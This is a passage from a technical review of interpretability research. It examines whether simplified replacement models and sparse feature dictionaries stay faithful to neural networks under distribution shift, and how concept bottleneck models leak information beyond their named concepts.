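Researchers usually fit a replacement model to ordinary data and test it on similar data, but the people who rely on it may care more about inputs nobody has tried yet. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change, as when a model trained on web pages receives financial filings, from semantic shift, in which the relation between inputs and correct labels changes. Most of the tests below involve covariate shift.

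### Accuracy and agreement

A network can perform well on new data even when its simplified version no longer predicts the network's behavior there. Two models with similar accuracy can make quite different mistakes, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of fidelity.

Two studies of accuracy under shift got conflicting results for sparse features. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that sparse features gave better accuracy on unfamiliar images than the vision models' original activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used a language model to train classifiers on eight tasks, then altered the test examples, for instance by changing the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. On the altered examples, classifiers that used sparse features often did worse than logistic regression on the original activations.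 Neither result shows whether the features still describe the original network, because a classifier can succeed with information that the network doesn't use.

### Bracket-matching transformers

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, directly tested whether simplified models match the original on new data. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. A finite-state machine for this task would need about 10^13 states, so a readable account has to describe a rule instead of listing states.

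The networks seem to have learned a rule similar to one people had already written for transformers. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is. The second finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is the one to close next. After "([]", for example, the depth is 1, and the most recent opening bracket at that depth is "(", so the network should allow ")".

The second layer does this with an attention head. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can read, then gives the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

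- They projected the keys and queries, which have 32 dimensions, onto the few directions that account for most of their size. They found these directions by singular value decomposition on 1,000 training strings.
- They grouped the keys and queries from the same strings into clusters and replaced each vector with the nearest cluster centre, as a codebook does.
- They gave all the attention to the best-matching position. This method, one-hot attention, doesn't depend on any data.

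They then compared each simplified network with its original on three kinds of strings, using 20,000 of each. The first kind had patterns of opening and closing brackets that appeared in training, but with different bracket types. The second had new patterns, and the third had brackets nested more deeply than in the training strings. The original networks were perfect on the first kind, nearly perfect on the second and about 75% accurate on the third.

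On familiar patterns, the four-dimensional version agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the four-dimensional version differed considerably from it. Simplifying by clustering produced the same kind of gap. Predicting the original's behaviour from these simplified versions would have underestimated how well it generalises.

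However, the comparison of patterns doesn't really test distribution shift. Friedman and colleagues also drew new strings from the training distribution without selecting for pattern. Nearly all of them had new patterns, because so many are possible, and the results were almost identical to those for long strings with new patterns. So the replacements failed on ordinary new samples, and the familiar patterns were an unusually easy test. The strings with familiar patterns were also short, with at most 30 symbols, though the researchers partly controlled for length by testing short strings with new patterns separately.

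On the deeper strings, which do come from a different distribution, an eight-dimensional version failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. The version with one-hot attention matched the original closely on every other test but did slightly better on the deeper strings, so a forecast of the original's performance based on it would have been too optimistic.

### What the simplifications lost

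The main directions in the keys and queries separate odd depths from even ones. This rules out half of the candidates, because a closing bracket is always an odd number of places after its opening bracket. The simplified networks kept this distinction better than the exact depth. They tended to attend too early in the string, usually by an even number of places. A network that confuses depth 5 with depth 3 will close the wrong bracket. With 16 clusters, most query clusters matched keys of the same depth, but a few mixed depths two apart.

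The original model sometimes makes the same mistake at shallow depths, so the simplified model correctly explains some of the original's errors on familiar data, but not its errors at greater depths. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the original model uses additional directions to represent those depths. If the keys have almost no component in some direction until depth 11, a decomposition of training strings will discard that direction.

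Fitting the simplification to more varied data might therefore help, but some features would probably still be lost. A feature can be essential for generalisation and still account for little of the variation in the activations, for example because it is rare. Friedman and colleagues compare this to the study of retinal neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Experiments with simple bars and grids could not have revealed what these neurons do.

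One-hot attention improves on the original for a different reason. On deep strings, the original often gives the correct bracket the most attention but also gives some to others. If the correct bracket gets 40% and six others get 10% each, the others can together outweigh it. One-hot attention prevents this by putting all the attention on the top bracket. Snapping a drifting state back to its code has a similar effect. Both changes improve the model's predictions but make it less faithful to the original.

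### Code completion

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger transformers, with four layers of four attention heads each. They trained these models to predict the next character in Java functions, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, and on Java with more deeply nested brackets. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

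Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages. The gap was small for spaces and keywords, and larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function. In the worst case, when a single head was reduced to 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on an unfamiliar language. This head seems to help copy earlier words, which requires it to find one exact position. More deeply nested Java code made no visible difference to agreement, perhaps because the context in real code often shows which bracket comes next.

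A third task was translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. There was no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, but there was a small, consistent gap on longer sequences. All these networks are tiny, and each test simplified only one component. Simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger errors.

### Why a feature dictionary can fail on new text

A sparse autoencoder or transcoder learns a dictionary of output directions, one for each feature, from activations on a particular body of text. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that new text can push the activations into directions the dictionary covers poorly.

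They find the r directions in which the new activations are largest, and the r main directions of the dictionary. If Π_new and Π_dict are the matrices that project a vector onto each set of directions, the "faithfulness gap" is

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

For example, suppose the dictionary covers only the direction (1, 0), but the new activations all lie along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting them onto (1, 0) keeps 0.6² = 36% of their squared length and loses 64%. The gap Δ between the two directions is √2 × 0.8 ≈ 1.13, and the maximum for one direction is √2 ≈ 1.41. Lim and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of the loss lies between two multiples of Δ². Here both multiples are one half, so the avoidable loss is Δ²/2 = 0.64, which is the whole 64%.

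The name is a little misleading, because Δ measures whether the dictionary covers the largest activations, not whether its features match the steps in the network's computation. Lim and colleagues note that the largest directions may not be the ones that affect the output.

A controlled experiment fitted a sparse autoencoder to a small network with 256 hidden units, then gradually rotated and stretched the input distribution while holding its total variance constant. The gap and the reconstruction error both grew with the shift. The network's activations had moved away from the directions the dictionary was fitted to.

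Lim and colleagues then tested GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, another older language model, on web text from after each model's training, on financial filings, and on prompts designed to induce false answers. They measured how much a transcoder's most important features matter to the prediction. If L is the model's score for the predicted token when it runs on the transcoder's output, the removal score is

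(L with all features − L without the top 32) / |L with all features − L with none|

If these three values of L are 10, 4 and 2, the removal score is 6/8 = 0.75. Lim and colleagues treat higher scores as better. In this table, "familiar text" is held-out text from each model's training corpus, and the gap uses 64 directions, for which the maximum is 11.31:

| Model and new text | Gap, familiar text | Gap, new text | Removal score, familiar text | Removal score, new text | Removal score, new text, after correction |
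|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, later web text | 5.89 | 6.17 | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2, financial filings | 5.89 | 9.79 | 1.011 | 1.025 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2, misleading prompts | 5.89 | 9.97 | 1.011 | 0.737 | 0.963 |
| Pythia, later web text | 7.73 | 8.72 | 0.746 | 1.091 | 1.354 |
| Pythia, financial filings | 7.73 | 10.75 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 1.652 |
| Pythia, misleading prompts | 7.73 | 10.46 | 0.746 | 1.021 | 1.693 |

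The gap widened in all six cases, as the theory predicts, but the removal score fell in only one. Scores on different texts are only roughly comparable, but these figures don't support the general claim that transcoders become less faithful under shift. The removal score is also a weak test of faithfulness. It compares the patched model with itself, so it can be high even if the original network works differently. A score above 1 means that removing 32 features has more effect than removing all of them, and it isn't clear why a score of 1.6 would indicate a more faithful model than a score of 1.

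### The proposed correction

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer changes the dictionary in two steps, without retraining. It first rotates the dictionary onto the main directions of the new activations, choosing the rotation that changes the dictionary least. It then adjusts each feature's direction by regression to reduce reconstruction error, with penalties for moving too far from the rotated version. The encoder stays the same, so each input still activates the same features to the same degree. The calculation takes under three seconds for either model, not counting the search for good settings.

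On GPT-2, the corrected transcoders scored better on all three of the paper's measures than every alternative, including transcoders retrained on 100 million tokens of new text. They also changed the model's prediction loss much less when their outputs replaced the original activations; on misleading prompts, the change fell from 0.0473 to 0.0014. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, a corrected sparse autoencoder improved the removal score only from 0.789 to 0.794.

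It is less clear that closing the gap causes the improvement. These are the results of each step for GPT-2 on misleading prompts, with the 32 directions used for that correction:

| Version | Gap | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcoder | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Regression only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both steps | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone removes the gap completely but makes the removal score much worse. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, however, Lim and colleagues chose rotation alone, and the scores improved. The full correction also raised the removal score on familiar text, from 1.011 to 1.109 for GPT-2, so part of the benefit has little to do with shift. The researchers chose the settings separately for each new dataset by checking the removal score and prediction loss on a held-out sample from it.

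The correction can change the explanation without changing the network. On a prompt that GPT-2 completes with "American", three features together favoured unrelated words over nationalities before the correction (−0.55) and the reverse afterwards (+1.39). Lim and colleagues had selected these features by their effect after the correction, which makes the change look more favourable. When they selected features beforehand, the direction of the effect stayed the same in 93% to 96% of cases.

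### New combinations of familiar concepts

Moving a dictionary onto new directions helps only if its features were already roughly right. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using artificial activations built from known concepts. Their training data paired the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Sparse autoencoders recovered the concepts poorly when the missing pair appeared.

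The encoder seemed a likely cause of the failure, because it has to identify the active concepts in a single pass and may have learned which ones usually occur together. To test this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced it with a slower procedure that searches for the best sparse description of each input separately. This procedure recovered the concepts almost perfectly with the true dictionary, but it still failed with the autoencoder's dictionary because many of the learned directions were badly wrong.

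This can happen because a single feature may stand for two concepts that usually occur together, and the mistake becomes visible only when one occurs without the other. An older dictionary learning method did better on small problems, but it also failed when the number of concepts was large.

### Can a refitted account predict behaviour?

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer needs activations from the new data, so someone must first collect new inputs and run the original network on them. The corrected dictionary may still describe further inputs from the same source, and Lim and colleagues did evaluate it on separate prompts. But they did not test a dictionary corrected for one shift on a different shift, so the study doesn't show that a corrected dictionary can predict behaviour on a kind of input that nobody has sampled.

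Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI research too often describes finished models in detail without predicting anything in advance. They are mainly concerned with predicting the results of training, but the same standard is useful here. A replacement model that has to be refitted for every new dataset only describes each dataset, because a prediction has to be settled before anyone looks at the new data.

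One way to obtain real predictions is to study the original network on familiar data and infer which rule it has learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings with one type of bracket. In the training data, checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets gave the same answers as checking for proper nesting. On new strings, the two rules disagreed. Some networks followed one rule, some followed the other, and a few used a third rule that looks only at the first symbol:

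| String | Equal numbers | Proper nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | accept | accept | accept |
| (() | reject | reject | accept |
| )( | accept | reject | reject |
|)( | accept | reject | accept |

The first two rows show the kinds of strings that appeared in training, and the last two show new kinds. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Networks with heads that made this distinction on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new strings.

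These heads were good predictors but not always part of the mechanism. Disabling them showed that some suppressed the nesting rule instead of supporting it. So an indicator can predict behaviour even when it is unfaithful as a causal explanation. The method is hard to apply to large language models because it relies on correlations across many trained networks and on knowing the candidate rules, neither of which is usually available.

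The networks with the first-symbol rule are a harder problem for replacement models. They classified familiar strings almost perfectly, which the rule alone cannot do, since it accepts unbalanced strings such as "(()". Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it only on familiar inputs. Fitting a replacement to the networks' outputs on familiar strings would not push it to include the rule, even though the rule determines what the networks do on new strings.

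Causal explanations can also help predict whether a language model's individual answers will be correct. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that internal variables that interventions had shown to affect the model's behaviour predicted correctness on unfamiliar inputs better than features chosen without regard to cause. This doesn't contradict the bracket study, because Huang and colleagues asked whether a known mechanism was working on a particular input, while Li and colleagues asked which of several rules a network had learned.

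### A practical test

A researcher who wants to use a replacement on unfamiliar inputs could test it as follows:

1. Fix the replacement and all its settings, then state which inputs and interventions it has to cover. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers a chosen distribution of questions about the original. A score for one distribution doesn't carry over to another.
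2. Test several kinds of shift. One-hot attention passed on new bracket patterns and failed on greater depths.
3. Report the accuracy of the original, the accuracy of the replacement and the agreement between them, including on inputs that the original gets wrong. Break down the agreement by type of prediction, since a good average can hide a failure on repeated words.
4. Fit a second replacement of the same kind directly to the new data. If it also disagrees with the original, the format is probably too restrictive. If only the first one disagrees, the problem is transfer.
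5. Repeat the interventions on new inputs. In the bracket study, the effects of disabling heads on familiar strings were only weakly correlated with the effects on new ones.
6. After any refitting, choose another kind of shift and record the replacement's predictions before running the original.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes the fourth comparison for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components. It also estimates how much a faithfulness score changes when only the sample of test examples changes. For example, if a replacement fitted to the new data agrees with the original on 96% of inputs and the transferred one agrees on 81%, the 15-point gap is informative when resampling the test examples moves the scores by 2 points, but not when it moves them by 20. On one dataset, an empty circuit scored almost as well as the full model,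 which made the normalised scores so unstable that resampling could move them by about 122 points.

Reconstruction error requires no labels, so it can warn of a poor match once a replacement is in use, even if nobody is comparing its outputs with the original's. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses this error to decide when sparse features should adjust an image classifier. When the error is high, the system leaves the classifier unchanged. This prevented most of the harm from badly fitting features and kept most of the benefit elsewhere. A low error is less informative, because even a small part that the replacement misses may determine the output.

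## Audits of concept bottleneck models: what the concept layer carries

Auditors of concept bottleneck models compare what the concept layer contains with what it should contain. Most of the replacement tests don't apply to these models because they have no original network to match.

### The architecture and three ways to train it

The first part of the model, the concept encoder, gives each concept a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the concept is present. The second part, the label predictor, computes the answer from these scores alone, often with a linear formula.

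Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on such models, point out that the design rests on a strong assumption. Once the concepts are known, the input must hold no further information about the label:

I(Y;X | C) = 0

where X is the input, Y the label and C the true concepts. The assumption fails if the concept list is incomplete. Without a concept for scales, for example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles from its concepts, however well it detects the others. The missing information is then either lost at the bottleneck or gets through in some other way.

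Designers can train the two parts in three ways:

- In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels, which are all 0 or 1. It receives the encoder's scores only once the model is in use.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns the concepts first, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's scores.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising a weighted sum of the label error and the concept error.

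Joint training pushes the encoder to put extra information about the label into the concept scores, because this lowers the label error. Sequential training does not push the encoder to do this, but the label predictor can still use any useful information that the scores happen to carry. An independently trained label predictor cannot learn during training that scores of 0.6 and 0.9 might mean different things.

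### How a correct concept can give away the answer

Suppose a dataset contains two equally common species, and both always have black wings. Knowing that a bird has black wings then doesn't help to identify it. A jointly trained model gives "black wings" a score of 0.6 for every bird of one species and 0.9 for every bird of the other. Both scores round to "present", so the concept predictions are 100% accurate. But the label predictor can identify the species by checking whether the score is above 0.75. If Ĉ is the predicted score,

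I(C;Y) = 0 bits, but I(Ĉ;Y) = 1 bit

One bit is all there is to know about a choice between two equally likely species.

The concept error does little to prevent this. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct value, so scores of 0.98 and 0.99 produce an average error of only about 0.015. Giving both species 0.99 would reduce that average by 0.005, but the label predictor would then have to guess between the species, which would add 0.69 to the label error.

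### Early evidence, and predictors that look in the wrong place

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces the finding to two 2021 papers. Margeloiu and colleagues examined concept encoders with saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each part of an image affects a prediction. They showed that an accurate concept predictor may rely on features unrelated to its concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous concept values let the label predictor use information about other concepts or the label itself.

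In 2025, Raman and colleagues added that concept predictions may depend on parts of the image where the concept isn't, which violates locality. For example, if most birds with hooked beaks in the training data also have dark wings, a predictor for "hooked beak" could rely on the wings.

Relying on the wrong features is a separate fault from leakage. A beak predictor that relies on the wings could output exactly 0 or 1 and carry no extra information about the species. It would still mislead anyone who took its output as evidence about the beak, and it would fail on a bird with a hooked beak and pale wings. The transformers of Del Río and colleagues probably failed for this reason when they inferred an object's shape from its colour.

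Saliency maps are themselves an interpretation method and may not be faithful. A stronger test would change the beak in the image, leave the wings alone, and check whether the beak score changes.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues proposed two measures in 2025. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept contains about the label than the true concept does, averaged over concepts. In the black-wings case it is one bit. Inter-concept leakage is how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than their true values do, averaged over pairs. It would be positive if the exact score for "black wings" also indicated whether the beak was hooked. Espinosa Zarlenga defines inter-concept leakage slightly differently, by comparing one concept's predicted value with another's true value, so figures from the two definitions aren't interchangeable.

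In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) computed both measures on a synthetic benchmark in which cartoon robots are sorted into two types by a known rule about their body parts. The rule depends partly on whether the feet are pointed or flat. The researchers replaced this concept with six specific foot shapes to imitate annotators who have seen only some of the robots. The test robots have ten foot shapes, so for 40% of them every foot concept is false and the concept list can't express whether the feet are pointed or flat.

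They compared four architectures on this incomplete list. The leakage values come from a single training run, and the accuracies are averages over ten:

| Model | What the label predictor mainly uses | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One value per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | A vector of 16 numbers per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | 85.8% |
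| Probabilistic | A random vector per concept, centred on a learned value | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | 86.1% |
| Energy-based | An encoding of the whole image | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | 74.0% |

The embedding and probabilistic models leak about twice as much information about the label as the standard model. This is expected, since they represent each concept as a vector, which can hold more information than the single value the standard model uses.

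Unless someone edits a concept, the energy-based model predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. It has the lowest leakage score, but that score is misleading, because its concept scores carry almost no extra information only as a result of the decision not depending on them. Reading them as the reasons for the decision would be a bigger mistake than with any of the other models. Low leakage is therefore reassuring only if the auditor has first confirmed that the label depends on the concepts.

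The measures can also give false alarms, because they detect information whether or not the label predictor uses it. Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether the predictor used it by replacing some concept values with the model's own yes-or-no answers, which removed any finer detail without changing any concept. The standard model's accuracy did not change, which suggests that the leakage in its scores didn't affect its decisions. When the concept labels for training came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the robots concerned. Some of this drop may come from giving the label predictor unfamiliar values, but the test still addresses faithfulness more directly than measuring the concept layer's content alone.

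### The missing constraint

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective, which requires each component of the representation to predict its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. A component could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. In the theory section's terms, the objective makes each component sufficient for its concept but doesn't make it minimal.

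Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, applies the information-bottleneck idea to each concept separately. If z_j is the component for concept j and c_j is the concept's true value, training tries to reduce

I(Z_j; X | C_j)

which is the information that the component carries about the image beyond the concept. In practice, each binary concept gets a fixed target of +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", and training adds a penalty proportional to

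Σ_j (z_j − target_j)²

If "black wings" has the value 2 for one species and 4 for the other, each is 1 away from the target of 3 and adds 1 to the sum. Moving both to 3 removes the penalty and the difference that revealed the species. Training also adds random noise to each component, which makes any small remaining differences hard to read.

To test the remedy, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images out of the concept list. They then trained one classifier to predict an omitted property from the true concepts alone, and another to predict it from the concepts and the model's representation. Their leakage score is the amount by which adding the representation reduces uncertainty about the property, divided by the property's entropy. For example, if the entropy is 2 bits and adding the representation reduces the uncertainty from 1.6 bits to 1.1, the score is 25%.

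These are some of the results. Shapes3D consists of computer-generated scenes in which the task is to name an object's shape and the hidden properties are the colours of the floor and walls. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and CUB contains photographs of birds:

| Model | Shapes3D leakage | Shapes3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CUB leakage | CUB accuracy |
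|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding | 15.8% | 100% | 27.2% | 73.1% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Energy-based | 47.1% | 100% | 18.1% | 74.4% | 4.5% | 77.1% |
| Stochastic, with hard concepts | 21.8% | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62.3% | 3.6% | 73.5% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
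| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On the photographs, the standard concept bottleneck retained about as much hidden information as a network with no concepts at all. Concept accuracy, the usual check, doesn't reveal this, since on CUB it was 96.3% for the standard model and 95.8% for the minimal model with the strong penalty. The energy-based model had almost no leakage by the measures of Parisini and colleagues, but it retained the most hidden information here on two of the three datasets, because this score covers the whole representation and not just the concept predictions.

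Some leakage doesn't help the model. On Shapes3D, the standard model's representation removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, even though orientation is irrelevant to the task. So the incentive in joint training can't be the only cause of leakage. Networks often retain information that the task doesn't require, as Kalburge and Lengyel found in their cue-combination networks. Nothing in the usual objective removes it.

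The minimal model does very well on the synthetic scenes, but on CIFAR-10 even the strong penalty reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the hidden information remains difficult for varied images.

The Shapes3D results also show that this leakage score can miss the most important leakage, in this case of the object's shape. Both the strong penalty and the hard concepts reduced accuracy to about 30%, so the listed concepts support roughly that accuracy. The model with the weak penalty was 100% accurate, so it must still have received the object's shape through its supposedly minimal concept layer. Its leakage score was only 2.5% because the score measures leakage of floor and wall colour, not shape. Comparing the model's accuracy with the best accuracy that the true concepts allow would have revealed the shape leakage.

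### Rounding the concepts

The stochastic model in the table is a hard concept model, a type that Havasi and colleagues introduced in 2022. These models round each concept prediction to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it, so the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 can't affect the decision. Some versions also model how the concepts depend on one another.

Rounding doesn't remove leaked information from the underlying representation. On Shapes3D, the stochastic model's representation leaked slightly more than the standard model's, although the label predictor had no access to the extra information. An encoder could also still leak information through wrong predictions. It could mark black wings as "absent" for one of the two species, and the label predictor could learn to identify the species from that error. Such errors lower concept accuracy, but a few among hundreds of concepts would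 hardly change the average. Training the encoder only on the concepts avoids rewarding these errors.

### Concepts added to a trained network

Few datasets have concept labels for every image. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models avoid the need for them by starting from a trained network. They freeze it, learn a projection from its activations to concept scores, and train a new classifier on the scores.

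Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a projection π faithful if it minimises the expected concept error

E[ L( π(f(x)), c ) ]

over the inputs of the actual task, where f(x) is the network's activation, c the true concepts and L the error. This is narrower than faithfulness as used elsewhere in these studies. It asks whether a score labelled "striped" tracks stripes, not whether the decision depends on that score. It is also a relative standard, since it would count the best available projection as faithful even if no projection of that kind could detect the concept well.

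Task accuracy can't show whether a projection meets this standard. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and we define two meaningless "concepts": the first number plus twice the second, and the first number minus the second. Their values are 5 and 2, from which a classifier can recover (3, 1) and then do whatever the original network did. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the activations lie in an m-dimensional linear subspace, m random projections are normally enough to recover them exactly. On CIFAR-100, post-hoc models with properly named concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random ones.

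### Learning concepts from other images

A post-hoc model can use concepts learned from a separate set of labelled images. A projection might learn "striped" from pictures of fabric and then be applied to animals, which is a covariate shift.

To study its effect, Schmalwasser and colleagues used synthetic images of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. The task was to sort images of single objects into 36 classes. They learned the concepts from four different sources and tested each resulting model in two ways. The first used a classifier trained on the model's concept scores, as usual. The second used the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, which works only if the scores mean what their names suggest:

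| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy on the source | Concept accuracy on the task | Task accuracy, trained classifier | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images with several objects, first set | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Images with several objects, second set | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

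On the usual measures, the model with concepts from abstract patterns has 98% concept accuracy on its own source and 100% task accuracy. But it classifies only 21% of the images correctly when its concept scores are taken to mean what their labels say. The trained classifier had learned to compensate for the wrong concepts.

Concept accuracy on the task is also an unreliable guide. On the first set of images with several objects, it was only 70%, yet the correct rule still worked almost perfectly. The concept directions for that set had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, so a plausible explanation is that the scores ranked the concepts correctly but had the wrong threshold.

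Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to tell from the activations which collection an image belongs to. If its error rate is ε, the distance between the collections is about

d = 2(1 − 2ε)

An error rate of 50% means the collections are indistinguishable, and d is 0. An error rate of 10% gives a d of 1.6. A result from learning theory implies that the concept error on the task is at most the error on the source plus d/2, plus terms for sample size and for how well any single projection could do on both collections.

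The guarantee is weakest when the collections are easiest to tell apart, which is when people need it most. If the classifier separates them perfectly, d/2 is 1, the largest possible average error for a score between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is uninformative. The distance still worked well as a rough indicator, and its correlation with the actual errors was above 0.9 across pairs of the four sources. These are synthetic images of simple objects, so the correlation may be lower for photographs.

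### Learning concepts from automatic labels

An image-recognition model can instead label the concepts in the task's own images. This avoids the shift between collections, but the automatic labels contain mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that random mistakes largely cancel out. When they flipped 25% of the true labels at random, the projection still identified 98% of concepts correctly, and the correct rule reached the same task accuracy.

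Labelling mistakes do lasting damage when they correlate with the network's activations. If the labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the projection learns to do the same. With labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector, concept accuracy was 85% and the trained classifier was 100% accurate, but the correct rule was only 4% accurate, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. The detector rarely found the concepts in these simple drawings. Since most concepts are absent from any one image, the 85% probably consists largely of correct "absent" answers.

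Schmalwasser and colleagues also suggest ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO ranked best of three, with the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3). But the model that used its labels did worst under the correct rule, where the model using CLIP's labels reached 54% and the one using DINOv3's reached 78%. The correlation can show that errors are systematic, but this result gives little reason to use it to choose a labelling model.

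### Wrong concepts and leaking concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues stress that a concept can be unfaithful in their sense without leaking, and vice versa.

A concept score can be unfaithful without leaking label information. For example, a broken detector for "striped" that gives every image a score of 0.5 is unfaithful because it doesn't track stripes, but a constant score carries no information about the label.

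Suppose that half the animals in each of two equally common classes have stripes. Photographs of the first class are sharp, so the best possible detector scores them 0 or 1. Photographs of the second class are so blurred that the stripes are invisible, so it always scores them 0.5. This detector is faithful because no detector could do better on these images. But its scores leak a full bit about the label, because a score is 0.5 exactly when the animal belongs to the second class.

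The second case also shows that leakage can come from a score that accurately reflects the detector's uncertainty. This can happen even when the encoder is trained without class labels, so sequential training doesn't prevent it. Rounding the score would only reduce the leak to about 0.3 bits, because the blurred photographs would all get the same answer while the sharp ones would still be split evenly. Rounding would also hide from users that the detector couldn't detect the stripes. An auditor therefore needs to check separately whether each concept is right and what else its value reveals.

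### The case for leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect to remove, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is a mistake when the concept list is incomplete, as it nearly always is. Labelling many concepts for every training example is expensive, and nobody can know every concept a future task will need. Automatic methods for finding concepts help, but models that use them still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks, which suggests that the lists these methods produce are incomplete too.

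A model that uses only an incomplete list of concepts can't be more accurate than those concepts allow. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people strongly disliked giving up accuracy for interpretability, and concludes that a useful model must get the missing information from the input. The aim should then be to control leakage.

"Benign" leakage has to meet two conditions. If R is the part of the representation that doesn't belong to any concept, it should carry all the information about the label that the concepts lack:

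I(Y;R | C) ≈ I(Y;X | C)

The information about each concept should also stay in a known place, so that someone can change the concept without changing anything else. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the label error when all concepts are set to their true values. The label predictor then learns to read the concepts from their assigned places and to use the rest of the representation for information the concepts leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests this happens because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and storing the same concept twice would be more complicated. In one experiment, a network trained with this term but without direct training on concepts still learned to represent them in the assigned neurons. Those neurons distinguished present concepts from absent ones with an average score of 81%, where 50% is chance.

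The main example is a model for bird photographs with 22 concepts and 500 extra units that have no labels. Espinosa Zarlenga compares it with an independently trained model that has only the 22 concepts:

| | 22 concepts and 500 extra units | 22 concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| How well concept scores separate "present" from "absent" | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The two models also seem to use the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each label predictor. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models, compared with 4.45 for two runs of the concept-only model. Without the additional training term, the overlap was 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore asks why anyone who considers the concept-only model interpretable should reject the leaky one. An incomplete explanation is still useful,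 and the concept-only model explains no more and is much less accurate.

### Do the concepts still explain the decision?

The argument about accuracy is convincing. In the robot benchmark, where a relevant concept was missing, the embedding and probabilistic models were more than 8 percentage points more accurate than the standard model and came close to the 88% accuracy of an unrestricted network.

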